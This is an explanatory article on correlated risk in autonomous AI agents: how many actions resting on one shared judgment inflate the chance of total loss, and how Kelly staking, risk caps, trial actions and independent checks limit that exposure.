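# Limiting how much an autonomous agent stakes on a single judgment

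## What it means for many actions to rest on one judgment

An autonomous agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions on its own, such as running commands, editing files or moving money. Most current agents use a large language model to choose each step. Many of their actions depend on something the agent believes and does not recheck, such as that a backup finished, that a customer agreed, or that a machine is only a test system. A shared judgment is a belief, assumption or model estimate that several actions depend on to succeed. The agent's correlated exposure is the total loss that would result if one shared judgment were wrong. Someone who reviews the actions one at a time will miss that exposure, because each action accounts for only a small part of it.

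Suppose an agent deletes ten databases from an old server and relies on backups, with a 95% chance for each database that a usable copy survives. That 95% could arise in two ways. Ten separate backup jobs may have run, each with an independent 5% chance of having failed. Or a single job may have copied everything, and the agent, having read one line in one log, is 95% likely to be right that the backup is complete. If the agent is wrong, all ten databases are gone. An auditor who looked at any single deletion would assign it the same risk in both cases.

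### All, one, or the total

Suppose the ten databases are parts of one accounting system that runs only if every part survives. With separate backups, the chance that all ten survive is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. With the single backup, it is 0.95. Sharing a judgment helps here because the agent has to be right only once instead of ten times.

Now suppose the ten databases are replicas of the same records, so one good copy is enough. Ten separate backups all fail about once in 10 trillion cases. The single backup fails once in 20, so relying on it lowers the chance of success from almost 1 to 0.95.

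If instead the databases belong to ten different customers and each loss costs $10,000, the losses add up. With either separate backups or a single backup, the expected number of failures is 0.5 and the expected loss is $5,000. But with separate backups the firm loses nothing 60% of the time, one database 32% of the time, two 7% of the time, and more than two about 1% of the time. With the single backup it loses nothing 95% of the time and $100,000 the other 5%. The average is therefore the wrong figure for a firm that could absorb a loss of $20,000 but not one of $100,000.

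These cases match the psychologist Ivan Steiner's 1972 classification of the work of human groups, which Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) apply to teams of language models in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*. In a conjunctive task the worst contribution determines the result, in a disjunctive task the best one does, and in an additive task the contributions sum. Li (2026) proves the general version of the arithmetic in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*. A suitably strong form of positive dependence lowers the chance that at least one step fails and raises the chance that all of them fail, but does not change the expected number of failures.

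Plenty of jobs fall between "all" and "one", and the point at which sharing turns from a help into a harm can come surprisingly early:

| Databases that must survive | Ten separate backups | One backup for all |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| At least 9 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| At least 8 | 0.988 | 0.95 |
| At least 7 | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| At least 1 | almost 1 | 0.95 |

An agent that can tolerate two losses out of ten is already better off with separate backups. In *Quantifying Dependence Effects on k-out-of-n Reliability Relative to the Independent Benchmark*, Torrado (2026) studies systems of this kind, which work as long as at least k of their n parts work. Torrado writes the system's reliability as its value under independence plus a series of corrections. Each correction is a dependence coefficient multiplied by a weight that depends on the system's design and operating level. Moderate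 dependence with a large weight can therefore matter much more than strong dependence with a small one. So knowing how correlated an agent's actions are is useful only once we also know how many of them need to work.

### Error correlation and joint probability

Error correlation measures how strongly the failure of one action goes with the failure of another, beyond what their separate failure rates imply. Take two deletions that each fail with probability p, and let q be the probability that both fail. Independent errors would make q equal to p². The error correlation r is the excess over that, on a scale where 1 means that the two always fail together:

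r = (q − p²) / (p(1 − p))

With separate backups q is 0.0025 and r is 0. With the single backup q is 0.05 and r is 1.

Usually a belief only partly determines whether an action succeeds. Suppose a deletion goes well 98% of the time when the backup is complete, and still goes well half the time when it is not, because somebody has another copy. The correlation r is then the variance in success rates between the case where the belief is true and the case where it is false, divided by the variance of a single result. Fortuna and Bertalanič use the same formula for test questions, where an unusually hard question corresponds to the false belief. For the databases, r is about 0.26.

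Joint probability is the probability of a combination of outcomes, such as all ten deletions failing, and the separate probabilities do not determine it. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two forecasters and a coin. The first thinks each toss is independent and has a two-in-three chance of heads. The second thinks the coin lands the same way every time, with a two-in-three chance that it is always heads and a one-in-three chance that it is always tails. Both give tails a one-in-three chance on any toss, so scoring them on single tosses would never distinguish them. But the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second gives it 1 in 3.

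Because of this distinction, an agent that needs only one success can do better with attempts that are each less likely to succeed, provided they rest on beliefs that will not all be false together. In another example from Wen and colleagues, a recommender picks two films for a viewer whose taste it does not know, and it succeeds if the viewer likes at least one. Two middling films each have a 62% chance of pleasing the viewer. Two others each delight one type of viewer and repel the other type, so each has a 50% chance. The second pair is the better choice because the viewer will almost certainly like one of them, while there is more than a one-in-ten chance that the viewer likes neither middling film.

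For three or more actions, the error correlations between pairs do not determine the joint probability of the whole set. Li constructs two cases in which three steps each fail half the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.08. All three fail together 4% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. The chance that at least one fails is 73% in the first case and 96% in the second, compared with 87.5% if the steps were independent. Positive correlation between every pair therefore does not guarantee that sharing a judgment helps when every action must succeed. Li's proof needs a stronger condition called association, which actions satisfy if they depend on one belief, are more likely to fail when it is false, and otherwise fail independently. Torrado similarly finds that in larger systems, a joint dependence among four components can change reliability without changing the dependence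 between any pair.

An agent that cares about total loss needs to estimate how many actions would fail if its belief were false, because the correlation between failures does not determine that risk. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a simple model of shared failure, in which a group of agents all have the same outcome with probability r (the correlation between their errors) and otherwise err independently. With r at 0.2, the chance of losing all ten databases is 0.2 times 0.05, or 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 10 trillion if the errors were independent. In the earlier variant, where a false belief still leaves each deletion an even chance, r is higher, at 0.26, yet the chance of losing all ten is only about 1 in 20,000.

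### The effective number of actions

For the spread of an average, the pairwise figure is all one needs. Take n results, each a success with probability p, with the same correlation r between every pair. The variance of their average, which *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives for agents that vote, is

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The first factor is the variance the average would have if the results were independent. It shrinks toward zero as n grows, while the second factor grows. Their product levels off at p(1 − p)r, so beyond some point, adding more actions barely makes the average steadier.

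Dividing n by the second factor gives the effective number:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of actions is the number of independent actions that would give the same spread of results as the n correlated ones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) uses this measure to count how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. The paper takes it from the statistician Leslie Kish, who in 1965 set out the correction for survey samples that come in clusters.

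With 100 actions and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, and the effective number is about 4.8. With 1,000 actions it is still only 4.98. The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 5 here, however many actions the agent takes. At a 5% failure rate, the expected number of failures in 100 actions is 5 with or without correlation, but the standard deviation is about 2 failures if the errors are independent and about 10 if r is 0.2. For the ten deletions that depend on a single backup, r is 1, so the effective number is 1.

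The effective number of independent actions matches only the spread of outcomes, so it is good for judging how far an average can stray but a poor basis for a limit on stakes. Five independent actions, each with a 5% failure rate, all fail about once in 3 million attempts. Under the simple model of shared failure, 100 actions with the same failure rate and a correlation of 0.2 all fail once in 100 attempts. An agent that treated those 100 actions as "about five independent ones" would underestimate the risk of losing everything by a factor of more than 30,000.

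### Where the sharing comes from

The simplest pattern is many parallel actions that rest on one belief, such as ten deletions that all rely on the same backup. The agent can issue all ten commands before it sees the result of any of them. The commands need not mention the backup, so they look like ten separate decisions in a log.

Many later steps can also depend on one early judgment. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes a system of 44 agents that decides how an institution should divide its money among 18 types of asset. The first agent classifies the state of the economy. In a March 2026 run, it chose "late-cycle with stagflationary risk", with medium-high confidence, and every later agent received that classification. The agents that forecast returns used it to choose among forecasting methods. It also affected how much weight the agents' votes had relative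 to numerical scores when they ranked 21 candidate portfolios, and the final agent based a fifth of its scoring on "regime fit". Some of the 21 portfolio methods, such as equal weighting, ignore return forecasts, so a wrong classification would not have distorted every part of the process. Still, a reader of the final memo could find several reasons for the allocation that all depend on the same classification.

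Sometimes the later step adds nothing. Li built a two-step security pipeline in which a language model first sorted network traffic into categories and then named the attack technique. In the original design, the technique label was just the category label under another name for all 20,958 samples, and the two steps' errors coincided almost perfectly, so the steps amounted to one piece of evidence. After Li replaced the second step with a separate classification task, the average correlation between the steps' errors was 0.30.

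A check can rest on the same belief it is meant to test. Before deleting anything, the agent might ask a second agent whether the backup is complete. If the second agent restores the databases and compares them with the originals, and misses a bad backup 5% of the time for reasons of its own, a false belief gets through once in 400 cases. This check is independent, meaning that its errors do not come from the same source as the judgment's errors. If the second agent instead reads the same line in the same log, a false belief still gets through once in 20 cases, even though two agents have approved the deletion. Partly shared errors also raise the risk considerably. Li calculates that two steps with a 5% failure rate each and a correlation of 0.298, the average from the security pipeline, would both fail about once in 60 cases, 6.7 times as often as independent ones. Correlation raises the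 risk here because a false belief gets through only when both the judgment and its check fail.

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on AI systems that share a common origin, notes that when reviewers run on the same model, a correlated failure can be indistinguishable from real agreement. In the investment system, agents write 42 reviews of one another's portfolios, but Ang and colleagues warn that if all the agents share a base model, their errors may be correlated in ways that peer review cannot fully detect, turning 21 methods into "a single hidden bet". They place the risk in the steps where a language model exercises judgment, since ordinary code does the portfolio calculations. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, predicted the losses of committees of language models more accurately when they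 allowed for correlated errors (R² of 0.967) than when they assumed independence (0.840).

### Why agents are prone to it

Human organisations also rest many actions on one judgment, and a wrong figure in an early memo can pass through three committees uncorrected. Agents differ partly in their speed. Ang and colleagues report that their system takes minutes to do work that normally takes teams of specialists days or weeks. An agent working at that pace can take many further actions before anyone discovers that the first was a mistake.

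Another difference is that the same model often handles every step. Ten employees checking a backup log would each draw on different past experience with backup problems, but ten copies of one model with the same prompt would not. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* notes that such copies often share systematic errors, which can outweigh the benefit of combining their answers.

Agents also write summaries, plans and files that they later use as the starting point for the next step. The investment system stores its economic classification in such a file. If an agent writes only "backup complete" in a note, it can't tell from the note later that the original evidence was one line in a log.

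The arithmetic is much clearer than how often any of this causes harm in practice. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that agents with the same base model or tools may fail in correlated ways, that errors can spread from one agent to the next, and that people have fewer chances to step in when an agent acts by itself. They add that, as of February 2026, empirical evidence for such failures in deployed multi-agent systems "remains limited". That assessment concerns failures across several agents, but a single agent can also go wrong by acting a hundred times on one mistaken belief.

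## How much to stake on one judgment

If losses simply add up, and the person or firm an agent works for (its principal) cares only about the average result, the agent can ignore whether its actions rest on a shared judgment when it decides how much to do. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, however the terms depend on one another, so if one deletion is worth making, ten like it are too. This is why the expected loss in the example of the ten customers' databases was $5,000 under either kind of backup.

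The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to limit correlated exposure has to say which assumption fails.

### When the average is the wrong target

One reason to limit the stake on a single judgment is the risk of ruin. *Diversification and limited information in the Kelly game* (Medo, Pis'mak and Zhang, 2008) describes a gambler who can repeatedly bet on a game that either doubles the stake or loses it. If the chance of winning is 0.6, staking everything in every round gives the highest expected wealth. After ten rounds, the gambler has on average 6.2 times the starting sum. But that average comes entirely from a 0.6% chance of having 1,024 times the starting sum, and the other 99.4% of the time the gambler has nothing left to bet, however good the next bet is. Irreversible losses are similar, because no later success can restore a customer's records once the only copy is gone.

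Each additional gain also tends to be worth less than the one before. Most firms would suffer more from losing $100,000 than they would benefit from gaining it, and they would accept a lower average result to reduce the variation. The principal may also have a limit, set by its cash, its insurance or the law, beyond which a loss is different in kind.

Learning between actions matters even to a principal that cares only about the average outcome. Suppose the agent deletes one database and tries to restore it before deleting the next. If all ten databases share a single backup, the agent learns from the first restore whether the others can be restored too. It therefore loses at most one database, and the expected loss falls from $5,000 to $500. If each database has a separate backup, the agent learns nothing about the other nine from the first restore, so the expected loss stays at $5,000.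 Relying on one judgment for all ten deletions is therefore better here, provided that the agent acts in stages and sees each result before the next deletion.

### The Kelly rule

In 1956 the physicist John Kelly proposed choosing the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. Take the same game, with a chance p of winning, and let the gambler bet a fraction f of current wealth each round. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many rounds the share of wins settles near p, so the logarithm of wealth grows per round by

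G(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

At the maximum the slope is zero, which means that p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), and hence

f = 2p − 1

If p is 0.6, the gambler should stake 20% of wealth, which grows by about 2.0% a round. Staking more raises the expected wealth but lowers the growth rate. At 40% the growth rate is slightly below zero, even though every bet still favours the gambler.

The formula for G is also the expected logarithm of wealth after one round. So the rule suits a principal that faces the bet only once, if it values wealth logarithmically. A more cautious principal should stake less.

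Few of an agent's actions are even-money bets. *Never Go Full Kelly*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a more general form of the rule, f = (p − q)/(1 − q), where q is the probability at which the bet would break even. Suppose each deletion saves the firm $1,000 if the backup is good and costs it $10,000 if not. The deletion breaks even at a probability of 10/11, or about 0.91. If the agent is right to be 95% confident, f is 0.45, so a firm with $100,000 should risk at most $45,000 on the single backup, enough to cover four deletions out of ten. If each deletion had its own backup, the firm could make nine. The rule excludes the tenth only because it would give the firm a tiny chance of losing everything.

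For a firm worth $100 million, the same calculation favours making all ten deletions with either kind of backup. Such a firm should pay less than $3 to get the average result for certain instead of gambling all ten deletions on the single backup. The risk-neutral argument is almost exactly right for a firm this size, as long as its other agents don't rely on the same backup.

### Several bets on the same judgment

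Now let the gambler make two independent bets at once, each with a 0.6 chance of winning and each for a fraction f of wealth. Both win 36% of the time and both lose 16% of the time. In the remaining 48% they cancel out. The growth rate is

0.36 ln(1 + 2f) + 0.16 ln(1 − 2f)

and it is highest when f is 0.2/1.04, or about 19%. This agrees with the general formula for two bets that Medo, Pis'mak and Zhang derive, f = (2p − 1)/(4p² − 4p + 2). The gambler can stake 38% of wealth in all, and wealth grows by about 4.0% a round, twice as fast as with one bet.

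If the two bets depend on the same judgment, they win or lose together, so the growth rate is 0.6 ln(1 + 2f) + 0.4 ln(1 − 2f), the same as for a single bet of size 2f. The best total stake is therefore 20% of wealth, or 10% on each bet, and it is still 20% with fifty bets on the same judgment. Splitting a stake into bets that win or lose together makes no difference, whatever value the principal places on wealth, so this part of the result does not depend on the logarithm.

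An agent loses more growth by treating two bets that share a judgment as independent than by treating two independent bets as one. If it stakes a total of 38% of its wealth on two bets that it wrongly thinks are independent, growth falls from 2.0% a round to 0.1%. With three such bets, it would stake 55% and lose almost 6% of its wealth a round. If it instead treats two independent bets as one and stakes only 20%, it still grows by 3.0% a round instead of 4.0%. *How to quantify the influence of correlations on investment diversification* (Medo, Yeung and Zhang, 2008) finds the same asymmetry for partly correlated bets. When the true correlation is 0.2, an investor who assumes too much correlation loses a little growth, while one who assumes none can lose wealth over time. An agent that is unsure whether two actions share a judgment should therefore lean toward assuming that they do.

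The same paper offers a shortcut for partly correlated bets. When the bets are equally correlated, the best total stake is roughly the best total for the effective number of independent bets. The 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index, with an average correlation of 0.32, amounted to about three independent bets. The effective number badly underestimates the chance of losing everything, but it works for choosing the total stake because the logarithm of wealth depends almost entirely on the mean and the variance when stakes are small. The shortcut becomes less accurate when the stakes take up most of the agent's wealth.

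### When the confidence itself is too high

So far we have assumed that the 0.6 and the 0.95 are correct. But an agent's confidence is an estimate, and the way it picks a judgment to act on tends to push that estimate up. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains why. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their value are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate will, on average, expect 0.85 and get zero. This disappointment arises because choosing the highest estimate favours options whose errors happened to be positive. With 30 such options, the average disappointment is about 2.

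The effect shrinks when one option really is better, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected an error in their simulation. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best one 73% of the time and still overestimates its value by 0.54 on average, rather than the 0.22 first published. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in online experiments, where companies tend to overestimate the effects of the product changes they choose to launch. An agent that weighs several explanations for an idle server and acts on the most convincing one makes the same kind of choice.

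Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The chooser starts with a view of how good such options usually are and adjusts each estimate toward it, adjusting noisier estimates more.

Work on betting leads to a similar discount. Metel (2017), in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, notes that putting estimated probabilities into the Kelly formula leads to overbetting, and credits Baker and McHale with deriving how far to cut the stake. As *Never Go Full Kelly* reports their rule of thumb, the bettor should multiply the Kelly stake by

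(p − q)² / ((p − q)² + σ²)

where p is the estimated probability, q is the break-even probability and σ is the standard deviation of the error in p. For an even-money bet with an estimate of 0.6 and a σ of 0.1, the factor is one half, and the stake drops from 20% of wealth to 10%. With a σ of 0.05 it drops only to 16%.

A commenter on the essay objects that this counts the uncertainty twice. If a bettor's 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time, the 60% already includes any doubt about the "real" probability. The mathematics supports this objection, at least for one bet at a time. Medo, Pis'mak and Zhang prove that a bettor who has only a probability distribution for p should stake 2p − 1, using the distribution's mean for p.

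The disagreement is largely about what the 60% represents. A bettor who has seen six wins in ten games and starts with no view of p should estimate p at 7/12, which gives a stake of 17%. Using the raw frequency of 6/10 gives 20%, which is too much. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) shows that betting a suitable fraction of the Kelly amount on a raw estimate is equivalent to betting the full amount on the estimate after Bayesian shrinkage. An agent should either bet a fraction of the Kelly amount or shrink its estimate, but not both. An agent that uses the top score from a list of candidates as its confidence has probably done neither.

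Evidence is mixed on whether discounting the stake helps in practice. Aldous and Bruss (2023), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, found it difficult to improve on the plain Kelly stake by allowing for error in the estimate. Metel simulated bets on Tokyo horse races, starting with 500 units of money and averaging the results over five sets of 1,200 races. Betting the standard Kelly stake left 1,039 units, and betting half of it left 743. The best result, 1,244, came from a robust method that required each bet to hold up under nearly all plausible values of the probabilities. This method bet on about half as many races as the standard rule but staked more on each. In this test, skipping doubtful bets worked better than making every bet smaller.

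Aldous and Bruss also show that the loss from a wrong probability usually grows with the square of the error, so small errors do little harm. But they exclude unlikely events with large consequences, which matter most for an agent deciding whether to trust a backup. If the true chance that the backup is good is 90% rather than 95%, every deletion loses money on average. The firm that risks 45% of its capital then has an expected growth rate of about −2% instead of the 1.2% it had counted on.

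### Three limits on the same ten deletions

A principal may prefer to give the agent a limit on risk and leave the stakes to it. What that limit measures decides whether the agent will spread its actions over several judgments or crowd them onto one. For the ten customers' databases, counting only the losses, the usual measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Ten separate backups | One backup for all |
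|---|---|---|
| Chance of any loss | 40% | 5% |
| Expected loss | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Value at risk (5%) | $20,000 | $0 |
| Conditional value at risk (5%) | $22,500 | $100,000 |

Suppose the principal caps the chance of any failure at 10%. With separate backups, the agent may delete only two databases, because deleting three would raise the chance to 14%. With the single backup, it may delete all ten, and even deleting ten thousand would not raise the chance of failure further. Such a cap encourages the agent to stake everything on one judgment.

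A cap on expected loss applies the risk-neutral argument as a rule. A cap of $5,000 allows the agent ten deletions in either case.

Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 5%. Capping it at $25,000 allows all ten deletions if they have separate backups, but only two if they share a single backup. It is the only one of the three limits that penalises concentration. It is easy to confuse with value at risk, which *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) defines as the level that the loss stays at or below with a chosen probability. The single backup causes no loss 95% of the time, so its value at risk at 95% is zero, which makes it look safer than ten separate backups.

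Shabadi and Alur use both measures to choose among chains of AI agents. They define a chain's loss as the largest loss of any agent in it, which suits requirements such as never leaking private data. This definition would not suit the databases, because losing ten would count the same as losing one. Their algorithm divides a permitted failure probability among the agents and adds up the shares. The sum is an upper bound on the chance of any failure, however the failures depend on one another, but it can be far too high. For ten deletions that each have a 5% chance of failure, the sum is 50%, but the true chance is 5% when all ten rely on the single backup.

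Conditional value at risk can also miss concentration. If the confidence rises to 99.9% in both designs, failures of any kind happen less than 5% of the time, so the worst 5% of cases contain every failure along with many cases in which nothing went wrong. The measure is then $2,000 whether there are ten backups or one. To prevent this, the principal has to look at a tail no wider than the chance that the judgment is wrong, which an overconfident agent will underestimate. An exposure cap, which limits the loss an agent may risk on one shared judgment at a time, does not depend on the agent's confidence. Its drawback is that it treats a judgment held with 99.9% confidence the same as one held with 60%.

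### Why confidence in each action is not enough

All of these calculations except the expected loss need the joint probability of the outcomes, which an agent does not supply if it reports its confidence in each action separately. Wen and colleagues show that this affects what an agent should try first as well as how much it should risk. In one of their examples, an agent can choose repeatedly among many actions. All but one succeed at random half the time. The remaining action either always succeeds or always fails, and the agent thinks these equally likely, so its confidence in every action is 50%. The best plan is to try that action first, because one attempt shows whether it always works. An agent that knows only the separate probabilities cannot tell that action from the rest, so the time it needs to find the best plan grows in proportion to the number of actions.

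They also prove that if an agent's joint predictions are close to the ideal ones, any decision that depends on the predicted outcomes will be close to the best available. Accurate predictions of single outcomes don't guarantee this.

The evidence is mixed on whether the distinction between joint and single predictions matters much in practice. Wang and others (2021), cited by Wen and colleagues, reported that joint scores add little to scores on single predictions. But *The Neural Testbed* (2021) reports clear differences between learning methods when its benchmark of simple synthetic problems scored ten predictions jointly. Neither result concerns language models that state confidence in their own actions.

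Uncertainty about the chance of winning doesn't change the Kelly stake for a single bet, but it correlates bets that share that chance, even if they would be independent were the chance known. Suppose two simultaneous even-money bets have the same unknown chance of winning, either 0.9 or 0.3 with equal probability. The mean is 0.6, so the Kelly stake for one bet alone is 20% of wealth. Both bets win 45% of the time and both lose 25% of the time, compared with 36% and 16% for independent bets with a 0.6 chance of winning. The best total stake on the pair is therefore 29% of wealth, compared with 38% for two independent bets.

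An agent can detect some of this dependence by asking how likely the second deletion is to have destroyed data if the first one did. The answer is still 5% if the deletions rely on separate backups, but 100% if they rely on the same one.

### One lasting error or a new one at every step

The same issue arises when an agent plans a sequence of actions using a model of the world that may be wrong. Planners often describe such a problem as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the rewards, and the probability of moving from one state to another. When those probabilities are uncertain, the planner must assume either that one error persists through the whole plan or that a new error appears at every step.

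An example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows why it matters whether an unknown probability stays fixed. From a starting state, one action leads to a good state with probability p and otherwise to a bad one. The other action has these probabilities reversed. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If p stays the same throughout, the agent learns from its first attempt which action works, and it collects 9.5 on average over ten rounds. If p is redrawn every round, past results are useless and the average is 5.

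If the agent must commit to all ten choices in advance, repeating the same action gives an average of 5 in both cases, but with a lasting p the agent gets either 10 or 0. If it instead chooses each action five times, it gets exactly 5 with a lasting p, because the two actions depend on the same unknown in opposite directions and so hedge each other.

Planners have a practical reason to assume a fresh error at each step. The standard method, dynamic programming, works backward from the end and gives each state a value that does not depend on how the agent got there. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that this works for an average over possible models if the model changes independently at every step, but can fail if one unknown model applies throughout. The agent's history then contains evidence about which model is true, and the best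 action depends on that evidence. If the same error persists, a planner that assumes fresh errors for convenience treats it as many independent errors and will greatly underestimate the chance of losing everything.

Planning for the worst case errs in the other direction. In Grand-Clément's example, a planner that treated the two actions' errors as unrelated would guard against both actions leading to the bad state, which no single value of p allows. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, criticise earlier methods for assuming that every uncertain number takes its worst value at once. They instead let errors affect only a limited number of states. If an imaginary opponent can decide where the errors fall as the plan unfolds, the planner can still work backward, counting how many errors remain. If the errors lie in fixed places unknown to the planner, finding the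 best plan is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also states that real uncertainties are often linked across states and that the linked problem is much harder to solve.

Mannor and colleagues justify their limit on the number of errors by assuming that states deviate from the model independently. If each of 100 states has a 5% chance of deviating, their formula gives at least a 99% probability that no more than 13 do. A plan built to withstand 13 errors is therefore reasonably safe when the errors are unrelated. But if all 100 estimates rest on one belief, either none are wrong or all are, and the plan fails whenever the belief is false.

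## Testing a judgment before acting on it again

Because the ten deletions shared one backup, a single restore could settle whether the other nine were safe. The more actions share a belief, the more such a trial is worth. Suppose an agent has 1,000 actions to take. Each gains 1 if a certain belief is true and loses 10 if it is false, and the agent is right to be 95% confident in the belief. If it takes all 1,000 at once, it can expect

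0.95 × 1,000 − 0.05 × 10,000 = 450

Now suppose it takes one action and learns immediately and reliably whether it worked. If it did, the agent takes the other 999, and if not, it stops. It can then expect

0.95 × 1,000 − 0.05 × 10 = 949.5

An agent that somehow knew the truth before it started could expect 950, so the trial costs only 0.5.

### What a test is worth

The value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do by deciding after an observation than by deciding without one. In the example, the agent can expect 950 if it learns the truth before deciding and 450 if it doesn't, so it should pay up to 500 for a perfect test. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the concept to when an agent should stop and ask its user a question, and credits the concept to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966).

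Suppose 1,000 actions rest on one belief that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and each action loses 10 if it is. A perfect test of the belief costs 20. The test is worth only 0.5 to any single action, so an agent that evaluates it separately for each action will decline it 1,000 times and risk losing 10,000. An agent that adds up everything resting on the belief will value the test at 500, run it once, and come out 480 ahead on average. An agent therefore has to know which of its actions share a judgment before it can tell whether the judgment is worth testing.

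A test is also useless if no result would change what the agent does. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery address that an agent stored sixty days ago. The agent should confirm the address before shipping something valuable, but for routine printed documents, checking is more trouble than a mistake would be. The paper's program, AMV-Guard, sits between an agent's planning and its actions and selects which remembered facts to check. In tests that varied only the size of the possible loss, it checked 0% of low-loss, 16% of medium-loss and 63% of high-loss cases. In the high-loss cases, it allowed no harmful actions, compared with a rate of 64% when it ignored the size of the loss. But it evaluates one proposed action at a time, so it would still treat a belief behind a thousand small actions as low-stakes.

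A trial action is only one way to test a belief. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, distinguish between acquiring missing evidence, transforming evidence the agent already has, and probing a system to see how it responds. An agent unsure whether a backup works could look for the job's full log, compare the backup's file list with the originals, or restore one database. The restore is the most informative because the deletions depend on being able to restore the backup, and the agent can do it before it deletes anything.

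### Exposure while the result is pending

Results often take time. If the agent keeps working and takes 50 actions before it learns how the first one went, it can expect

0.95 × 1,000 − 0.05 × 500 = 925

Each further action taken before the result arrives lowers this by 0.5, until at 1,000 actions the agent is back to 450.

The number of actions at risk is the agent's rate of action multiplied by the detection delay, which is the time between a wrong action and the discovery that it was wrong. At 10 actions a minute and a delay of 5 minutes, that makes 50. Multiplying by the loss from each action gives a rule of thumb:

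exposure = rate of action × detection delay × loss per action

Here the exposure is 10 × 5 × 10 = 500. The rule holds until the agent runs out of actions. For an agent that works this way, the Kelly rule limits the 50 actions whose results are still pending, rather than all 1,000.

Under this rule, a fast agent whose mistakes surface slowly puts many tasks at risk. A person who handles 20 such tasks an hour, and hears of a mistake after three hours, has 60 tasks at risk. An agent that handles one a second finishes all 1,000 in under 17 minutes, long before anyone complains about the first. If an agent becomes ten times faster, its mistakes have to surface ten times sooner to keep the number of tasks at risk the same. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes an AI agent that fixes faults in Google's online services. After each attempted fix, the agent waits for a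 set period to see whether the problem has gone away before it tries anything else.

Waiting for the result also causes losses by delaying the work. An agent that carries on at 10 actions a minute adds 100 a minute to its exposure, which adds 5 a minute to its expected loss, so it should pause if the delay would lose less than 5 a minute. This holds however long the result takes, as long as the agent would still be working when it came in. If the result takes a week, the agent would have finished long before, so waiting can save at most about 500. It should then wait only if a week's delay would lose less than that.

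### Checks that miss some errors

So far the test has been perfect. Suppose instead that a check passes every true belief but also passes half of the false ones. Out of 1,000 beliefs held with 95% confidence, 950 are true and all pass, while 25 of the 50 false ones pass as well. By Bayes' rule, the agent's confidence after one pass should be

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.974

If the agent runs five independent checks, a false belief passes all of them only once in 32 cases, and confidence rises to

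0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 / 32) = 0.998

But if the five checks have the same blind spot, every false belief that passes the first also passes the other four, so confidence stays at 97.4%. If the agent takes all 1,000 actions when the belief passes, the plan is worth 934 with five independent checks, but only 700 with one check or with five that share a blind spot.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives the general limit. If p is the starting confidence and b is the share of false beliefs that the checks never catch, no number of checks can raise confidence above p / (p + (1 − p)b). Han also works out what happens when the checks overlap only partly. In this example, an answer starts with a 50% chance of being right and each check misses 30% of wrong answers on average:

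| Checks passed | Confidence if independent | Confidence with an error correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

Errors that get past the early checks are mostly ones that this kind of check is bad at catching, so each later check is less effective. After ten passes, the chance of an error is about 3,000 times what the agent would calculate if it assumed the checks were independent. Han advises using a different model or a different source of evidence instead of adding more checks. Papapanagiotou and colleagues similarly require that the agent writing a program be isolated from the agent writing its tests.

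In simulations, taking a majority vote of repeated checks helped less when the checks tended to make the same errors. In *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026), a single check had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers) of 0.66. A majority vote of five checks raised this to 0.77 when their errors were independent and to 0.71 when the errors shared a cause in the prompt. When the errors were strongly aligned, the vote scored 0.65, slightly worse than a single check.

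Random audits take less work than running several different checkers. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) compares the two in a simulation where a single checker leaves an error rate of 0.25. Four checkers with separate blind spots lowered it to 0.14 but required four checks for every item. Perfect audits of a random 40% of items lowered it only to 0.22, because most of the audits fell on items that the original checker already judged well.

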